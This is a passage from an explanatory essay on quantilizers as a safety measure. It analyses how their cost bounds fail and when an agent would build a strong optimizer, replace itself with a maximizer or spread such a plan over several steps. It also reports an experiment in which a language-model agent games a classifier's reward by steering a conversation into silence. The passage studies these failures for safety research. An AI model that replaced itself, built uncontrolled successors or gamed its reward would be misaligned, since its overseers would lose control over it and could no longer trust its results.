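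Carey proves that if hidden effects have no upper or lower limit, only sampling from γ itself retains a guarantee. Hidden harms and benefits can average zero under γ while the harmful policies rank highest, however large those harms and benefits are. Unlimited hidden effects seem the more realistic assumption for a capable agent with a broad task, since it could do a great deal of unrecorded good or harm.

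Quantilizing also loses its advantage if hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not. Carey finds that the best guarantee then comes from either maximizing U or imitating the demonstrations. This result rarely helps with successors, because designers who could be sure that a strong optimizer would do only modest harm would have much less need for a quantilizer.

The bound does give quantilizers an advantage over another common compromise, an agent rewarded for a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to the demonstrations. Such an agent tends to settle on one best action. If there is a continuous range of actions, each single action has probability zero under γ, and Carey shows that the hidden loss can then be arbitrarily large. In delegation, a high enough score could outweigh any fixed penalty for being unusual, whereas a quantilizer makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely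 as it is under γ, however high the policy scores.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer tasks in which the agent's score differed from the designer's goal. In one, the goal was for a simulated hopping robot to stay up and travel forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers came closer to the designer's goal than the trained maximizers did. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at playing pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only task in which hidden effects could never be positive. The agents could not build successors in these tasks, so the results are evidence about how quantilizers handle a flawed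 score in general.

### Whether γ is really low in cost

The cost bound is of little use unless the designers know the expected harm of sampling from γ. Suppose they watch people at work for a week and find an expected harm of 0.01. A 0.01-quantilizer then causes an expected harm of at most 1 within a week. Suppose also that 2% of the people start projects that produce a strong optimizer years later, with a harm of 1,000 each. The designers could not learn this from their week of observation, but it raises the long-run expected harm under γ to at least 20, and the bound then allows an expected harm of 2,000.

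Rare policies cause a similar problem. Carey's robot task used 3,835 demonstrations. If none of that many demonstrations produced a strong optimizer, γ(M) could still be about 0.0008 at the 95% confidence level, and a 0.01-quantilizer could build one about 8% of the time. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on that chance, designers would need about three million demonstrations without a strong optimizer, and they would need to be able to recognize one. Carey also notes that his quantilizers learned from samples of γ and only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. A learned approximation might make M more probable than it was among the demonstrators.

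Making γ safer can also make it less useful. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from MIRI, call the choice of γ the main problem with quantilizers. A random policy from the top 1% should probably solve the task, while a random policy from all of γ should still be safe. If one human attempt in 1,000 succeeds at a hard task, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates people will succeed only 10% of the time. The designers could lower q to 0.001, which would make success certain if the successful attempts all ranked highest, but the limit on harm would be ten times as loose. They could instead add policies to γ that no person would follow, but then they couldn't rely on people's track record to show that γ is safe.

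### When a machine takes the same action

The proof assumes that a policy has the same cost no matter who carries it out. Designers who trust γ because people have followed these policies without doing much harm are assuming that the machine will do no more harm by following them. Suppose one of the policies is "write a program that looks for profitable trades and leave it running". When an average programmer does this, the program is probably mediocre. A more capable AI following the same policy might write a very strong one. If the machine's version of a policy can do up to m times as much harm as the human version, the quantilizer's expected harm can be as high as m/q times the expected harm from people. For m = 1,000 and q = 0.01, that is 100,000 times.

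Designers could avoid part of this problem by describing policies in more detail. The same keystrokes produce the same program whoever types them, so a γ over exact keystrokes would contain mostly mediocre trading programs. But the same keystrokes can have different effects in different circumstances. A person who copies all the files on their computer to another machine has made a backup, while an AI that does the same may have made a second copy of itself. Many copies of an AI might also simultaneously carry out a policy that people had only tried one at a time.

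### Optimizers inside the search

A quantilizer has to find out which policies score well before it can draw one. With q = 0.01, the agent can simply sample several thousand policies from γ, score them all, and pick one at random from the top 1%. If q is one in a billion, it would need billions of samples, so the designers would probably want a search that constructs good policies directly. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain elements that implement adversarial strategies. A powerful search might find and run one of these before the agent has chosen a policy.

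*Mild optimization* calls such unintended optimizers "daemons". It considers a satisficer's mildness secure only if the satisficer thinks with fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and if it creates nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A quantilizer with an elaborate search would not meet that standard.

The cost bound covers some of the damage a daemon could do. If a daemon corrupted the scores so that the most harmful policies ranked highest, the agent would still give each policy at most 1/q times its probability under γ, because the proof works for any ranking. With q at one in a billion, though, this limit would be very loose. The bound would not apply at all if the daemon tampered with the random draw or sent messages over a network during evaluation. The cost c(a) is the cost of the action the agent eventually draws, so it leaves out any harm that occurs while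 the agent is still choosing.

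## How likely the base distribution makes a maximizer

The limit γ(M)/q is of little use until designers can estimate γ(M), which depends on the base distribution γ. γ(M) is tiny for random programs and can be close to 1 for a uniform choice among outcomes. For human behavior it is in between, depending on whose behavior the designers copy.

### Random programs

The simplest γ chooses a policy by coin tosses, without involving people. Each policy is written as a computer program, and each toss determines one bit. If the programming language is *prefix-free*, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, a given n-bit program has probability 2^−n, because the first n tosses must match its bits and later tosses make no difference.

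In 2021 itaibn0, a pseudonymous forum writer, argued that a quantilizer with a γ like this is in practice a maximizer with a short output. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n scores about as well as a perfect optimizer that can choose only among policies of at most n bits. Either agent may need a few extra bits to match the other, but the number of extra bits, c, doesn't depend on n or on the goal.

To see that the quantilizer can match the optimizer, let s be the best policy of at most n bits, and let q = 2^−(n+c). The probability of s under γ is at least q. The quantilizer collects policies from the top of the ranking until their total probability is q. If it reaches s, then s has enough probability to fill whatever remains, so the quantilizer never goes below s. Every policy it might draw therefore scores at least as well as s.

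The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of pseudorandom policies, which a short program generates as if drawing them from γ. About one in every 2^n of these policies is in the top 2^−n fraction. The chance that none of the first 10 × 2^n is in that group is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000, so the optimizer can almost certainly specify a policy in the group by its position in the list. This takes about n + 3.3 bits, plus a fixed number for the program that generates the list.

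The second half of the proof concerns a typical draw from the top group, but the average value of a draw can be much higher. If one draw in a thousand from that group is worth a million and the others are worth 1, the quantilizer's expected U is about 1,000. The optimizer would have to look about a thousand times further down the list to find the valuable policy, which would take ten more bits.

The number of bits that corresponds to a given q is log₂(1/q):

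| q | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 19.9 |
| One in a billion | 29.9 |

A letter in an ordinary text file takes 8 bits, so, ignoring the constant, a 0.01-quantilizer does about as well as an optimizer that can't send a single letter. A similar cost bound also applies to both. Every policy available to the n-bit optimizer has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) under γ, so choosing one with certainty multiplies its probability by at most 2^(n+c).

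itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure for this reason, because MIRI's researchers had already thought about controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with the idea. But an optimizer with 6.6 bits of output is hardly dangerous. Its problem is that it can't do much. As one commenter pointed out, almost all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so its designers would need a minuscule q before it made any coffee.

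A minuscule q is what lets a maximizer in. Suppose that the shortest program that builds a maximizer of U takes K bits, so that its probability under γ is about 2^−K, and that it ranks above everything else:

| 1/q | Probability of building the maximizer |
|---|---|
| 2^(K−20) | About 1 in a million |
| 2^(K−10) | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 2^(K−1) | 1 in 2 |
| 2^K or more | 1 |

If K were 1,000, a 0.01-quantilizer would build the maximizer with a probability of about 10^−299, the same as for any other action that took 1,000 bits to describe. As q fell from 2^−980 to 2^−1000, that probability would rise from about one in a million to certainty, because the maximizer would then fill the whole top fraction. The failure that *Embedded Agency* describes would therefore come with little warning.

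The main objection in the comments was that nobody has to use random programs. Suppose people control the coffee robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. If the designers train a model to imitate them and use it as γ, a 0.25-quantilizer should always succeed, because the top quarter of γ contains only successful attempts. The commenter who gave this example thought a form of the equivalence still held, and compared the quantilizer to an imitator of people whose 2-bit random seed is chosen by a superintelligence that can output nothing else. The superintelligence can then choose among four human attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

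When another reader asked whether γ was supposed to be uniform, itaibn0 replied that the argument needs only about 1 in 2^n random policies to carry out any given policy that takes n bits to specify. Random movements might do this by canceling out except for a few purposeful ones, or by typing the policy into another computer and then switching the agent off. This is a weak condition for random behavior, but human behavior doesn't meet it. People would have to act out every 30-bit program about once in a billion times, and there are many short programs that no one would ever follow. The reply shows that the argument covers more than one way of encoding random policies, but it doesn't answer the objection about human behavior.

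### Uniform choice among outcomes

Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that quantilizers with a uniform γ, like maximizers, usually choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes. They use "power" to mean having more outcomes to choose from.

Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Staying alive is the more powerful choice, because it leaves two endings open. Suppose that the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders. A quantilizer whose γ gives each ending a probability of one third behaves as follows:

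| q | Orders in which survival is likelier | Orders in which they are equally likely | Orders in which death is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (a maximizer) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At every q, at least twice as many orders favor survival as favor death. The general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. If the values of any utility function are rearranged among the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many rearrangements make a quantilizer more likely to choose from B than from A as do the reverse. The same holds for satisficers and many other decision rules that depend only on expected utility.

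Turner and Tadepalli call such rules *retargetable* because changing the utility function changes which outcome the agent picks. If a rule picks death for one utility function, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it pick the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes it pick the apple. The argument doesn't require the agent to optimize hard, so making the agent milder doesn't remove the tendency.

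The theorem has an implication for building successors, although that isn't its subject. A strong optimizer can bring about outcomes that nothing else could. If the set of outcomes that require a strong optimizer contains a thousand copies of the set of outcomes that don't, then γ(M) is at least 1,000/1,001 when γ is uniform. The agent would then build a strong optimizer almost every time, even at q = 1, so the danger in this case is already present in γ before any quantilizing.

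But this is an odd γ to trust, because choosing uniformly among outcomes is very different from choosing uniformly among movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that can reach a random destination is already highly competent, whereas the robot with random motor commands never gets off the floor.

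The result can also reverse if γ isn't uniform. Suppose γ gives death a probability of 0.98 and each of the other endings 0.01. At q = 0.5, the cherry and the apple together have at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the agent's probability, so death is more likely than the other two combined in all six orders. Designers who want an agent to avoid power can, in principle, give the powerful options a low probability under γ, and the theorem is no reason to think this will fail.

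A set of options can also be larger than another without containing a copy of it. Suppose an agent can choose outcome 1 for certain, or either of two lotteries between outcomes 2 and 3, one with a 70% chance of outcome 2 and the other with a 70% chance of outcome 3. There are more lotteries than certain outcomes, but no relabeling of the outcomes turns the certain outcome into a lottery. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximizer chooses outcome 1 in four of them, because 9 for certain is better than a 70% chance of 10.

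Even where the theorem applies, it counts rearrangements of a utility function, which doesn't measure how likely a real designer is to choose one of them. Designers tend to write utility functions with some structure, such as a score that rises smoothly with the amount of coffee. David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the sort of power-seeking that arguments for existential risk from AI depend on.

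Turner drew a more practical lesson that doesn't depend on a uniform γ. Designers will probably keep running the agent until it does something interesting, so γ needs to be safe among the policies that do, not just on a random draw. Suppose 99.9% of the policies in γ accomplish nothing, 0.09% do the task safely, and 0.01% do it by building a strong optimizer. A single random draw produces a strong optimizer 0.01% of the time, but designers who redraw until the task gets done will get one 10% of the time. A 0.001-quantilizer that ranks success above failure also produces one 10% of the time, on its first draw.

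### Human behavior

A γ based on human behavior may not keep M out, even though people can't rewrite their own minds as maximizers. One reader who discussed this with Gillen pictured γ as the things people do in a particular setting, through a particular user interface. That γ wouldn't include the action "modify yourself so that you are no longer a quantilizer", because people aren't quantilizers and can't take that kind of action. The reader conceded that people could still create a successor.

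Self-modification can't be completely ruled out either. Engineers often edit software, and a quantilizer is software. If the interface gives access to the files the agent runs on, an edit that an engineer might make to any other program could change the agent itself. The designers can prevent this by keeping those files out of reach.

Successors are harder to exclude, because building strong optimizers is ordinary work in AI research. This is an inference from how developers make AI systems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models of the time as products of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from a model that only predicts text. Whether the result belongs in M depends on how much the penalty restrains it, but the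 same training code can run with a weaker penalty or none.

The value of γ(M) therefore depends on whose behavior the designers copy. With invented but not absurd numbers, it might look like this:

| Source of γ | γ(M) | Highest probability that a 0.01-quantilizer builds a strong optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Programmers | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| AI researchers | 1 in 20 | 100% |

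An agent meant to do AI research would need the last of these, unless its designers found a way to remove M from γ. Within a profession, γ(M) also depends on the task. A programmer fixing the layout of a web page has little reason to train a powerful optimizer, but one trying to win a forecasting contest may have good reason to. Designers could lower γ(M) considerably by collecting demonstrations only of the task they want done.

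The successors people build are usually fairly harmless, but if the people who train the most powerful systems also get the best results, their projects will fill the top fraction.

Gillen preferred a base distribution γ that covers a much wider range of behavior, because he thought that a γ that only "ruled in" known human actions would restrict the agent's abilities too much. The alternative is to start with a broad γ and rule out what seems dangerous. Any dangerous behavior the designers overlook may then remain available, whereas it would be improbable or absent in a γ based on human actions.

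### Learned imitations of people

In practice, γ would be a model trained on records of human behavior, and its errors can make M more probable than it is among people.

Suppose that people never take a certain action x, while the model gives it a probability of 0.5% and otherwise matches them exactly. Researchers often measure such errors by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the human probability of each action and the model's, averaged over what people do. Using natural logarithms, the divergence here is ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats, so the model seems very accurate. But if x ranks highest, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it half the time, and a 0.005-quantilizer takes it every time. The cost bound still holds relative to the model, but it fails relative to people, because it would require a 0.01-quantilizer to take x at most 100 times as often as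 they do, and they never take it.

Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen however small the measured error is. They study agents with a KL budget, a limit on how far an agent's behavior may diverge from a base model's, and they describe quantilization as closely related. A q-quantilizer never raises a probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its KL divergence from γ is at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01.

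Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people choose their actions. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−length, where length is the number of bits in its program, and loses weight when it predicts people's actions badly. The problem arises because the imitator considers such a wide range of hypotheses.

Any hypothesis about people has a variant that predicts the same behavior until some event E happens, and from then on predicts a search for a policy that scores above a chosen level on U. One example of E that the researchers give is the agent being about to send an email to the White House. If E has never happened, the two hypotheses have made the same predictions, so no record of human behavior can tell them apart. The variant has a lower weight only because its program is longer.

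The extra length, Δ, includes the bits needed to describe U and E, a small constant for the search procedure, and a technical term that depends on the target score and on how well the imitator predicted the past. The twins together keep at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives that much probability to a policy that becomes a near-maximizer as soon as E happens, even if the people it learned from would never act that way.

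This result applies fairly directly to quantilizers. Suppose E has just happened and the agent draws a whole policy, using the imitator as γ. If q is 2^−Δ or smaller, every policy it can draw scores at least as well as the near-maximizer, for the same reason that a quantilizer over random programs matches the best short program. If Δ is 50 bits, q would have to be about one in 10^15 or smaller. A 0.01-quantilizer's q is far larger than that, so the theorem is mainly a concern for agents that need a very small q to do their work.

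More training data helps little. The limit in the theorem doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only makes the simplest event that has never happened more complex, which increases Δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It therefore eventually grows more slowly than the base-2 logarithm of the amount of data, which rises by only about 10 when the data grows a thousandfold. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

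### An experiment with a language model

Nobody can run the idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. It had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A quantilizer with the same limit could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 22,000 under the smaller budget and about 485 million under the larger one.

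The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used enough of its budget early on to establish the silence, and needed little more to maintain it. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost all of its budget on the same switch and succeeded only some of the time.

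GPT-3.5, another language model, compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent moved more than 10 nats away from real people even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

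Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget fixed didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the agent had more time to benefit once it had used its budget to switch to them. A small divergence per word is therefore little reassurance when the agent acts for a long time.

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a simple behavior that its base model hasn't learned to rule out, but that behavior, silence, isn't a strong optimizer. Cohen and colleagues also say they didn't verify the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple, and silence was simple for other reasons. The claim about high-reward policies connects their argument to M, so the evidence that a learned γ makes maximizers probable remains theoretical.

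If a learned model is asked for better work than people can do, it may predict what a powerful AI would produce, since no person could have produced it. One suggestion is to ask only for good human work and feed the results back into the model as training data, so that the standard of good work rises gradually. But if each round kept the best 5% and the model learned only from those, three rounds could raise a policy's probability by a factor of 20³ = 8,000. A policy in M that started at 1 in 8,000 could then become certain, although no single round used a small q.

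### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the more plausible hypotheses about how people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

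If the true description of people's behavior is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. For a quantilizer this would restore the cost bound relative to real people, because

Q(a) ≤ (pessimistic probability of a)/q ≤ (human probability of a)/q.

The designers can make the true description as likely as they wish to stay in the set by keeping more hypotheses. This also leads to more disagreement among the hypotheses and more requests for help. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that the probability of asking for help eventually falls to zero.

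When the paper appeared, no one knew how to build a practical version of the pessimistic imitator. The paper suggests that a group of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. Even a perfect version would only stop the agent from doing things that people never attempt. People do attempt to build strong optimizers, so the pessimistic imitator would bring γ(M) back down to its human value, which is far from zero among AI researchers.

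### The region at the top

Gillen thinks that simple distributions over policies don't clearly distinguish policies that create optimizers from policies that don't, so there is "always a region at the top" where most of the probability is on creating an optimizer.

Program lengths suggest why. Suppose that a policy that does a task directly takes D bits to describe, and one that builds a strong optimizer to do it takes K bits. Their probabilities under a γ of random programs are about 2^−D and 2^−K. If no other policies succeed, the optimizer's share of the successful probability depends only on the difference between D and K:

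| D − K | Share of successful policies that build a strong optimizer |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

For an easy task, the direct policy is shorter and the optimizer's share is small. A direct policy for a harder task, such as designing and running a new kind of factory, would have to specify many details. A policy that builds an optimizer has to describe only the goal and a way of searching, so D tends to grow faster than K as tasks get harder. Changing q doesn't alter the shares in the table. If q is large, the agent mostly fails at the task, and if q is small enough to ensure success, it builds a strong optimizer with the probability shown.

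The weak point of this argument is the size of K. A program that tries every possible policy in turn can be very short, but it would never finish. An optimizer that works in a reasonable time needs knowledge about the world or a good way of acquiring it, and either one adds bits. The direct policy may need much of the same knowledge, but for a narrow task it needs only a small part of it. So D may stay below K for many of the tasks people want done.

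Gillen's "always" could still be right for such tasks, because the top region can be very small. Suppose that direct ways of making coffee have a total probability of one in a million under γ and succeed 99.9% of the time, while policies that build a strong optimizer have a total probability of one in a trillion and succeed 99.99% of the time, so they rank first. At q = one in ten million, the agent reliably makes coffee and builds an optimizer only once in 100,000 times. If q is lowered to one in a trillion, the agent builds an optimizer every time, but its chance of making coffee rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

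## Choosing step by step, and whether the agent would replace itself

A quantilizer that draws a whole policy at the start only has to carry it out, so it makes no difference whether the agent is still a quantilizer after the draw. The policy may include writing and running a maximizer, and the limit γ(M)/q covers that case. Self-replacement matters when the agent chooses repeatedly, because one choice can then determine what kind of agent makes all the later ones.

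The basic guarantees cover a single choice. Carey points out that his definitions fit a task with many steps only if each "action" is a complete policy and the scores are totals for the whole episode. But a capable agent can hardly rank complete policies, because each one must include a response to everything that might happen. Gillen considers this one of the two core difficulties of reflective stability. He expects realistic agents to need a method that does only about as much computation as the next few actions require.

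### The incentive to replace itself

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer has one decision to make now and another later. Under γ, the later options' U values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The quantilizer will draw from the options between 0.9 and 1, so its expected U is 0.95, whereas a maximizer would get 1. The agent scores each present action by the U it expects to follow. Ordinary actions leave the later decision to the quantilizer, so they score 0.95. Replacing itself with a maximizer scores 1, so that action ranks first.

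If γ gives that action a probability of 0.001, the agent takes it with probability 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. This is a small risk for one decision, but it accumulates if the opportunity keeps coming up:

| Opportunities | Chance of replacement when sampling from γ | Chance for the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

The agent in this calculation has no preference for staying mild. It ranks replacement above carrying on, and usually carries on only because replacement is improbable under γ. If γ gave replacement a probability of 0.1 or more, the agent would replace itself at the first opportunity, whereas an agent that valued mildness would refuse however probable replacement was. The quantilizer also has no reason to protect its way of deciding. Locking its code against changes would score no better than carrying on,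 and slightly worse if the lock prevented it from becoming a maximizer later.

*Mild optimization* describes a quantilizer as acting as if an adversary could make improbable outcomes arbitrarily bad, and this suspicion might give an agent a real preference for staying mild. An agent that applied it to its successors would see a maximizer as dangerous, because a maximizer aims for one narrow outcome that the adversary could spoil. But a quantilizer that ranks its next action by U gives building a maximizer the top score, and is cautious only in drawing its action at random. Making the ranking itself cautious requires a different kind of goal that rewards staying mild.

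### When replacement is worth a turn

The example made replacement free. If the agent has to give up a turn to rewrite itself, replacement pays only when enough decisions remain. Let the present options also have U spread evenly from 0 to 1, let replacement earn nothing this turn, and let n be the number of decisions still to come. Replacement is then worth n. An ordinary action at the edge of the top tenth is worth 0.9 now and 0.95 for each later decision, or 0.9 + 0.95n in total. Replacement enters the top tenth only if n is greater than 18. (This ignores the small chance that the agent will replace itself later.)

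The same calculation for other values of q, with γ still giving replacement a probability of 0.001, shows two effects that pull in opposite directions:

| q | Gain from a maximizer per later decision | Later decisions needed | Chance of replacement once it ranks high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | More than 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | More than 18 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | More than 198 | 10% |

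A milder quantilizer has more to gain from becoming a maximizer but is less likely to draw that action. A stronger quantilizer already performs almost as well as a maximizer, so the change is worthwhile only if the task is long, but in that case it is much more likely to draw the action.

Designers might therefore give the agent short tasks. In this example, a 0.1-quantilizer with ten decisions left would never replace itself, because replacement would fall below the cutoff and get probability zero. This protection depends on the even spread of U. In the trading example, where one plan scores 40 and the next best scores 9, a 0.2-quantilizer expects 24.5 per decision and a maximizer expects 40, so a single later decision is enough to put replacement in the top fifth. The incentive to replace itself is strongest when a few options score far above the rest, and designers have the most reason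 to distrust those scores.

### A choice between two successors

A reader in the discussion with Gillen asked about a γ that gives equal probability to building a quantilizer and building a plain optimizer. The reader saw no reason why the agent would pick the quantilizer.

The ranking supports this doubt. Return to the example in which replacement is free, and suppose γ gives each kind of successor a probability of 0.001. A quantilizing successor with the same q and the same abilities is worth exactly as much as carrying on, so it ties with ordinary actions. A maximizing successor ranks above them all. If tied options share the remaining probability in proportion to γ, the results are:

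| q | Builds a maximizer | Builds a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.099% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

As q shrinks, all of the increase goes to the maximizer. The quantilizing successor does better if another advantage, such as faster hardware, lifts it above ordinary actions. The two successors are then equally likely until q falls below 0.002, when the maximizer begins to displace the quantilizer. The agent is never more likely to build the quantilizer than the maximizer, whatever the value of q.

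A γ that favors quantilizers can reverse this. Suppose both successors rank above ordinary actions and γ gives the quantilizer a probability of 0.01 and the maximizer 0.0001. A 0.1-quantilizer then builds a quantilizer 10% of the time and a maximizer 0.1% of the time, preserving the hundredfold difference. At q = 0.001, however, it builds the maximizer 10% of the time and the quantilizer 90%, and at q = 0.0001 it always builds the maximizer. A γ based on human behavior is unlikely to favor quantilizers this way, because AI developers have very little practice in building them.

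### Plans spread over several steps

An agent can also build a strong optimizer through a series of actions, none of which would produce one alone. A trading agent might rent extra computing power, collect market data, write a training program, remove the program's limits and connect the result to its account. Suppose that γ gives each of these five steps a probability of 0.01, regardless of the earlier steps. The probability of all five under γ is then 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

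If the agent quantilizes whole policies with q = 0.1, the plan's probability is at most ten times its probability under γ, or 10⁻⁹. If it quantilizes separately at each step, it can raise each step's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The whole plan then has probability 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times its probability under γ. In general, n separate draws can multiply a plan's probability by (1/q)ⁿ.

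Designers could restore the original limit by making each draw milder. With five draws, each with q = 0.63, the total increase is again at most tenfold, because 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.1. But the agent then does less useful work. Suppose it makes five unrelated choices, each among options with U spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Method | Highest probability of the five-step plan | Average U per choice |
|---|---|---|
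| Sampling from γ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.50 |
| Five draws with q = 0.63 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.68 |
| One draw of a whole policy with q = 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.72 |
| Five draws with q = 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 |

The difference grows with the number of choices. Over 100 choices, a whole-policy 0.1-quantilizer averages only about 0.55, because nearly all policies in the top tenth mix good and bad choices. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this example shows the dilemma such games create. An agent that draws a whole policy once does barely better than γ, while one that draws each of the 100 choices separately still averages 0.95 but can make a plan up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as γ does.

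The 10⁻⁵ is an upper limit, which the agent reaches only if every step ranks in the top tenth when the agent considers it. For an agent that looks ahead, the early steps may add little value. Suppose the finished optimizer would raise expected U from 0.95 to 1. After four steps, the fifth adds 0.05. At the first step, the agent has only a 0.1⁴ chance of completing the rest, so the plan adds 0.000005 to that step's score. This will seldom change the ranking unless the alternatives are nearly tied. The early steps therefore get their full increase in probability mainly when they are useful for other reasons, as renting computing power and collecting data often are.

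People who begin a project tend to continue it, which makes the whole plan far more probable under γ. If γ gives the first step a probability of 0.01 and each later step 0.5 once the previous ones are done, the plan has a probability of 0.000625. A single draw with q = 0.1 can raise this to 0.00625. Separate draws can raise the first step to 0.1 and make each later step certain, so that the agent completes the plan 10% of the time. The increase is 160-fold instead of 100,000-fold, but the resulting risk is much greater.

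### Gillen's claim about sampling step by step

Gillen thinks his argument for a single choice, which assumes that U is accurate on average under γ, extends to agents that act repeatedly. He proposes sampling each action conditional on the previous ones, "according to the quantilizer distribution", and says the result will be reflectively stable "in the same way". Whether he is right depends on which distribution the agent conditions on its previous actions.

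Suppose the agent first works out the quantilizer's distribution over whole policies, and then samples from that distribution one action at a time. The probabilities of the successive actions multiply to the probability of the whole policy, which is at most 1/q times its probability under γ. In the five-step example with q = 0.1, the first four steps might have conditional probabilities of about 0.01 each and the fifth 0.1, for a total of 10⁻⁹, so the tenfold increase applies only once. Gillen's claim is correct for this procedure and needs only his original premise. But the agent has made a single decision and revealed it in five stages. To calculate the conditional probabilities, it still needs to know which whole policies rank in the top fraction, so it loses the saving in computation that made step-by-step choice attractive.

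The claim fails if the agent ranks its options afresh at every step. For a single draw, his premise of an average gap of at most ε between U and V limits the chance of following a policy that builds an optimizer with a gap of at least D to ε/(qD). After n fresh draws, that chance can be as high as

ε/(qⁿD).

With the same numbers as before (ε = 0.001, D = 100 and q = 0.01), the limit is 1 in 1,000 for one draw, 1 in 10 for two, and 10 for three, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The five-step plan is a counterexample. If it leads to a gap of 100, it adds only 10⁻¹⁰ × 100 = 10⁻⁸ to the average gap, so the premise can easily hold. Yet a 0.01-quantilizer that draws afresh at each step can raise the probability of every step from 0.01 to 1 and carry out the plan with certainty. Looking ahead doesn't prevent this, because once the later steps are certain, the estimated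 value of the first step includes the plan's entire benefit.

One way to repair the argument is to make ε much smaller. It would have to drop from 0.001 to 10⁻¹¹ to keep the chance at 1 in 1,000 over five draws.

The alternative is a bound at each step, which would require the average gap for the next action to be at most ε after every history the agent can reach. Actions that complete a harmful optimizer then have a probability of at most ε/D under γ at each step. The agent's total risk over n steps is at most nε/(qD), a bound that now grows in proportion to the number of steps. With the same numbers, it is 1 in 200 for five steps and 1 in 10 for 100.

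This condition is much stricter than Gillen's, because it applies even after histories that almost never occur under γ. Once the trading agent has taken four of its five steps, the last has a probability of 0.01 and a gap of 100, so the average gap at that point is at least 1, or 1,000 times the limit. But people reach that point only once in 100 million attempts, so designers who watched them would probably never learn that the condition fails there.

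Gillen also says that observations don't change the argument if U and V are averages over the possible environments. This is true of whole policies, which already specify a response to each observation. But if the agent ranks its options again at each step, the condition has to hold in every history that the possible observations create.

Carey's experiments show how a designer might approximate the safe procedure. His quantilizers ranked complete recordings of the task, kept the best fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings action by action. The ranking happened only once, so the network did not rank its options again when choosing each action.

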